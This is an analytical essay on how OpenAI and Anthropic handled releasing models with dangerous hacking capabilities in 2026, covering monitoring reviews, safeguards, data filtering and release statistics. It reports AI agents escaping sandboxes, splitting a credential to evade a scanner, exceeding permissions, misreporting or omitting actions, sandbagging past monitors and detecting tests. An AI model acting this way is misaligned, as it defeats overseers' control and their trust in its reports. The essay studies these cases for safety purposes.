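Outside reviewers have seen only parts of the system. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face accident with another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but METR (2026), the report on that investigation, does not cover OpenAI's planned remedies. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models for its experiments.

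The two groups also each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine its monitoring. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public version was a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information.

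Those repairs apply to the monitoring system as it stood in July. OpenAI made separate changes after 20 September to keep models offline, and even a full verification of the repairs would not check those changes.

The reviewers estimated that only about 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring (CNA, *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*). OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so the share may now be higher. Before restoring live access, the company could publish a new figure from an outside reviewer and the time its staff take to stop a run after an alert.

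## Releasing AI models with known tail risks

A released AI model handles far more tasks than it did in testing. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide what to do with several models that they knew had a small chance of causing severe harm. They withheld one, paused and restarted another, and released others with restrictions.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model that is good at hacking can do serious damage. A malicious user can get it to help with an attack, or the model can take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Some safeguards protect against only one of these.

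### Four options

Here, the practice is offering a particular model to users, and the hazard is a dangerous capability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. The purpose is to do the work users want done. Most users want programs, research or spreadsheets, which they can get without the dangerous capability.

| Option | Ending or improving | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Do not release the model | Ends the practice for that model | Use by staff, and the chance of theft |
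| Remove the dangerous capability | Removes the hazard and keeps the practice | Anything the removal missed, or that users can put back |
| Limit who may use it | In between: the practice continues with fewer people | Misuse by approved users, and the model's own harmful actions |
| Release it with safeguards | Improves the practice | Requests and actions that get past the safeguards |

A withheld model still exists, just as SAC still had its bombs after 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that an AI project's key ideas would leak even with security that tight, and that rivals would stay close behind. If he is right, withholding a model mostly gives its developer some time before rivals build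 a similar one.

Removing the capability is closest to Kletz's advice. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research neglects this approach.

Limiting who may use a model is an administrative control, but safeguards are more varied. A company can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, add separate programs called classifiers to block them, and run monitors that stop an agent when it misbehaves. Most releases combine several of these.

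### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, sets a Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had.

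The evidence included a test on 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Astra exploited them much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a protected browser opened a file. Another attack gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

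OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. A small group of testers got its most advanced hacking functions, and the company planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Everyone else got a version that refuses requests for such hacking, with classifiers and monitors as further safeguards.

This made the model safer without removing the hazard, because the capability is still inside the model that everyone uses. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and a request that the model accepts still has to get past the classifiers. But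 attackers choose their requests and learn from refusals, so an average over a fixed set of requests is a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed.

The restrictions also hinder people who defend computer systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers, who can use freely available models with the safeguards removed. This is a better reason to approve trustworthy defenders quickly than to lift the restrictions for everyone, which would give attackers a stronger model too.

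OpenAI also has a financial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a separate model for security work, to a limited number of customers.

A specialist model could let a company leave the strongest hacking skills out of its general one. OpenAI has not done this so far. Its next general model, released twelve days after GPT-6 Cyber, was better at exploiting software than GPT-6 Astra.

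### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, not a new level of hacking ability. Internal tests found that it sometimes exceeded its permissions without asking and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

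These faults may be connected to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. An agent that keeps going despite obstacles is more useful, but it may also get past obstacles meant to stop it.

Cancelling the release gave up relatively little value because customers still had GPT-6 Astra. In the break-even formula, that value was only the difference between two versions of a product. OpenAI also planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions, so it did not lose its investment.

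The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Infobae's news report *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes stricter safeguards and continuing problems. In a test using recent V8 and Chrome flaws, the model ran code of its choice in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI therefore tightened the default restrictions, which it admits make the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work.

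But GPT-6.2 Astra also omits obstacles from reports on its work more often, and OpenAI released it while still investigating why. The omissions resemble one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1, though they may be milder, or OpenAI may have judged that its monitors make up for them. Jain's explanation in September did not include a numerical threshold, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the new model met the standard.

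### A long-running agent inside OpenAI

Earlier in the year, OpenAI had given some of its staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the test's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its results on GitHub.

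In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces, rejoined them when the program ran, and wrote that it did this to get round the scanner. A control that checks one action at a time could pass each step as harmless.

OpenAI paused access because its tests had missed this behaviour. It wrote new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged that all the ones they missed were of low severity.

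One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, but it timed out before it did anything. Judging its severity by that outcome would be like judging the Goldsboro accident by the absence of a nuclear explosion, although far less was at stake with the command.

OpenAI restored limited access, and on 20 July it reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. Few people were using the model, so harm was less likely while OpenAI found out what the tests had missed.

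### Anthropic's two levels of safeguards

In June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity to cause serious damage. The company kept this arrangement for version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November.

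When Fable's classifiers detect a dangerous request, a weaker Claude model answers instead. This is more robust than relying on the strong model to refuse, because the weaker model has fewer dangerous capabilities that someone could misuse. But it fails if the classifiers miss the request.

Anthropic set the first classifiers cautiously, and they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Almost all of the sessions in which they intervened were probably harmless. If one session in 10,000 is malicious and the classifiers intervene in 4 percent, they would intervene in 400 of every 10,000 sessions, and at least 399 of those would be harmless.

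The company has since reduced these interruptions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if the classifiers have become better at recognising innocent requests. To check this claim, an outside reviewer would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company is also letting more organisations apply for access to Mythos.

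Choosing customers carefully does not change how the model behaves on its own. Anthropic tested more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 21 percent of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Even an honest defender who used Mythos 5.1 was exposed to its greater tendency to do this.

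It is also unclear what would make Anthropic choose a stricter option. It had expert teams work on biology tasks with version 5.2, and none of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's safety report, Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed the company's next threshold for biological danger, but objects that nobody knows what score would have crossed it. If the company sets the threshold only after seeing the results, it can easily choose one that the model has not crossed.

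OpenAI and Anthropic released the models with the most dangerous hacking skills, while OpenAI withheld one that was unreliable in ordinary work. A company can release a model with dangerous hacking skills and restrict its hacking functions, because few customers need them. It cannot restrict ordinary tasks in an agent sold for office work, so if the agent may exceed its instructions on any task, the company has to correct the fault or withhold the model.

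### Removing knowledge from the training data

Refusals and classifiers control a capability the model already has. In the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from gaining dangerous capabilities in biology.

They filtered the text before training, using a list of terms to find documents that might be relevant and then a classifier to select which of those to remove. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, to compare the results. Training from scratch is expensive, but it gives much better evidence than comparing unrelated models that differ in many other ways.

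Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the topics the researchers had chosen as stand-ins for biological weapons, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected text. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge after training, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

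Filtering has limits. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, so an agent with a web browser may regain much of what the filter removed, at least where the material is public. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Finally, a test of knowledge is only a proxy for whether someone could make a weapon.

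The method seems to work best for hazards that depend on specialised facts found in a limited set of documents. Hacking is a harder case, since a model that understands programs well enough to repair them can probably find their weaknesses. Removing that ability could make the model much less useful to programmers and defenders.

A company has to decide before training starts whether to filter the training data. If it discovers the danger afterwards, it must train again or fall back on methods that are easier to undo.

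### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can tighten a classifier, close an account or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it elsewhere.

Publishing a model's weights removes most of its safeguards. Users can run the model without the classifiers and monitors, and can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The publisher can delete its own copy but not anyone else's, so it can't suspend use of the model after an accident.

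The GitHub case shows how quickly copies spread. OpenAI soon closed its agent's submission, which contained a faster way to train a small language model. By then other people had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The information was harmless, but closing the submission would not have contained dangerous information either.

Keeping the weights private leaves open the option of publishing them later, the kind of value Arrow and Fisher described. However, open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and let people use it without depending on one company. For a model with no serious tail risk, those benefits may well justify publishing the weights.

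Before publishing a model, the developer should remove every safeguard that an attacker could remove, make a serious attempt at fine-tuning, and test the result. It should also allow for better attack tools and methods in the future, because the published copy will still be available then. Filtering training data is one of the few improvements that can survive such tampering, so *Deep Ignorance* is most relevant to open models.

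Keeping a model's weights private doesn't make its release fully reversible. Thieves may steal the weights, and a rival can train another model on its outputs, a method called distillation. But either way an attacker has to take something the company is trying to protect, and the company still controls the service that most people use.

### What 10,000 clean runs leave open

Suppose a company tests an agent in 10,000 independent runs and sees no serious violation of its instructions. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If customers then start a million runs a day, that bound allows

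1,000,000 × 3/10,000 = 300

failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the test cannot show this.

Most failures would probably do little damage. But if one in a thousand did severe harm, 300 failures a day would still mean about two severe cases a week. The company would need about three million clean runs to show that there would be no more than one failure of any kind a day.

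Even a large test can't rule out daily failures once a model is widely used. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. But even if 54,000 runs had produced no flags, the upper bound on the failure rate would still allow about 55 failures a day at a million runs a day.

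A monitor that catches 99 percent of failures would cut 300 a day to three, but only if it catches the failures that testing missed about as well as the ones its designers knew about. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt this, because Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

A staged release can supply more evidence. If a company allows 10,000 runs a day for 100 days and detects no failures, the upper bound on failures falls to three a day at full scale. A staged release is reasonable when the likely failures are small enough to learn from, but less so when the first one could be severe. Companies also may not wait that long. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 after 75 days.

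None of this arithmetic covers malicious users well. Ordinary customers run into a failure by chance, but an attacker searches for one and can use it repeatedly after finding it.

### Why test results may not carry over

The rule of three also assumes that tests resemble real use. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe. The airliner's version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

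Two tests of the same AI model can also point in opposite directions. OpenAI built one from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, puts Sol's figure at 48 percent.)

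However, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that others will install. The Next Web reports that Astra completed an attack of this kind in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent. The runs were simulations with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off.

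Both results can be correct. Training may have taught Astra to avoid the kind of shortcut that caused the July accident without making it careful in other situations.

Newer models may also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of it than earlier models. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, tests will underestimate its failure rate. It might behave the same either way, but an evaluator can't assume so. One check is to compare test results with a sample of transcripts from real use.

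Some failures may go unnoticed. OpenAI found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately perform badly in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide. Even so, a run with no visible violation is weaker evidence of safe behavior than it was for earlier models.

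### The competition argument

A company that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a competitor that does not. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Its revised policy of February 2026 dropped the promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for this change is based on substitute risk. If the more careful company stops, less careful ones will set the pace of development, and it will lose money and influence it could have used to improve safety. The public would then face a similar danger a few months later, with weaker safeguards.

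The benefit of one developer pausing alone depends on how long the pause delays the risk. Suppose releasing a model brings a 1 percent yearly chance of an attack costing $100 billion, and a competitor will release an equally dangerous model in three months regardless. Withholding the first model then avoids only three months of risk, or an expected loss of $250 million. Permanently ending such releases would avoid much more, but $250 million could still exceed the profit from the model over those three months.

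The argument is also weaker for misuse than for accidents. Attackers can use whichever model has the worst safeguards, so a careful company doesn't protect anyone from them just by staying in the market. It has to use its position to reduce the harm, for example by helping defenders repair software before attackers get models with weaker safeguards.

Another objection is that every competitor can reason the same way, and then nobody stops. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In that model, spending on safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner. A company that cites its safeguards as a reason to go faster could increase the risk in this way.

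In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to match it.

Amodei's position is consistent with the February policy, because someone can believe that pausing alone achieves little but pausing together achieves a lot. The polio campaign had a similar reason for withdrawing type 2 vaccine everywhere at once. But a company that will pause only if the others do can carry on for as long as the companies fail to agree. Its position would be more convincing if it also named the conditions under which it would stop alone.

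OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is modest evidence that a company can hold back a model on its own without serious financial harm. The company had a replacement seven weeks later and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. This suggests that companies should not treat every delay as ruinous. However, the delay was short and an older model was still on sale, so the case doesn't show whether a company could withstand a year's pause.

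### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Armed bombers and plutonium experiments are useful cases for working out what to ask, but AI differs from them in at least three ways that affect the answer.

First, AI has many developers. Only SAC flew the armed bombers, so one order was enough to disarm them, but no company can end the release of dangerous AI models by stopping its own. Hatz cites critics of the comparison who add that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private firms do much of the research. Some proposals would control advanced computer chips much as governments control the material for nuclear weapons. Such controls could slow the training of new models, but they would do far less about copies of model weights that people already have.

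The second difference is that the hazard keeps changing. A B-52 with four hydrogen bombs was about as dangerous in 1967 as in 1966, so each year's crashes helped predict the next year's. But GPT-6.2 Astra was much better at exploiting software than the model it replaced eleven weeks earlier. A safeguard that was adequate in September may not be in November. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when users connect it to better tools.

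Third, AI models are becoming more valuable, whereas missiles had largely replaced the armed flights by the time they ended. Models are becoming more capable and, in some cases, cheaper. OpenAI, for example, charged developers 20 percent less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. As more people rely on models, ending their use will mean giving up more. SAC's delay made the flights easier to stop, but a company that waits for an accident before restricting a model will probably find stopping harder.

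Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful despite such differences, since learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Here the lesson is that the companies have to repeat the decision for each model, and that a strict option is easiest to choose before customers depend on the model or anyone has published its weights.
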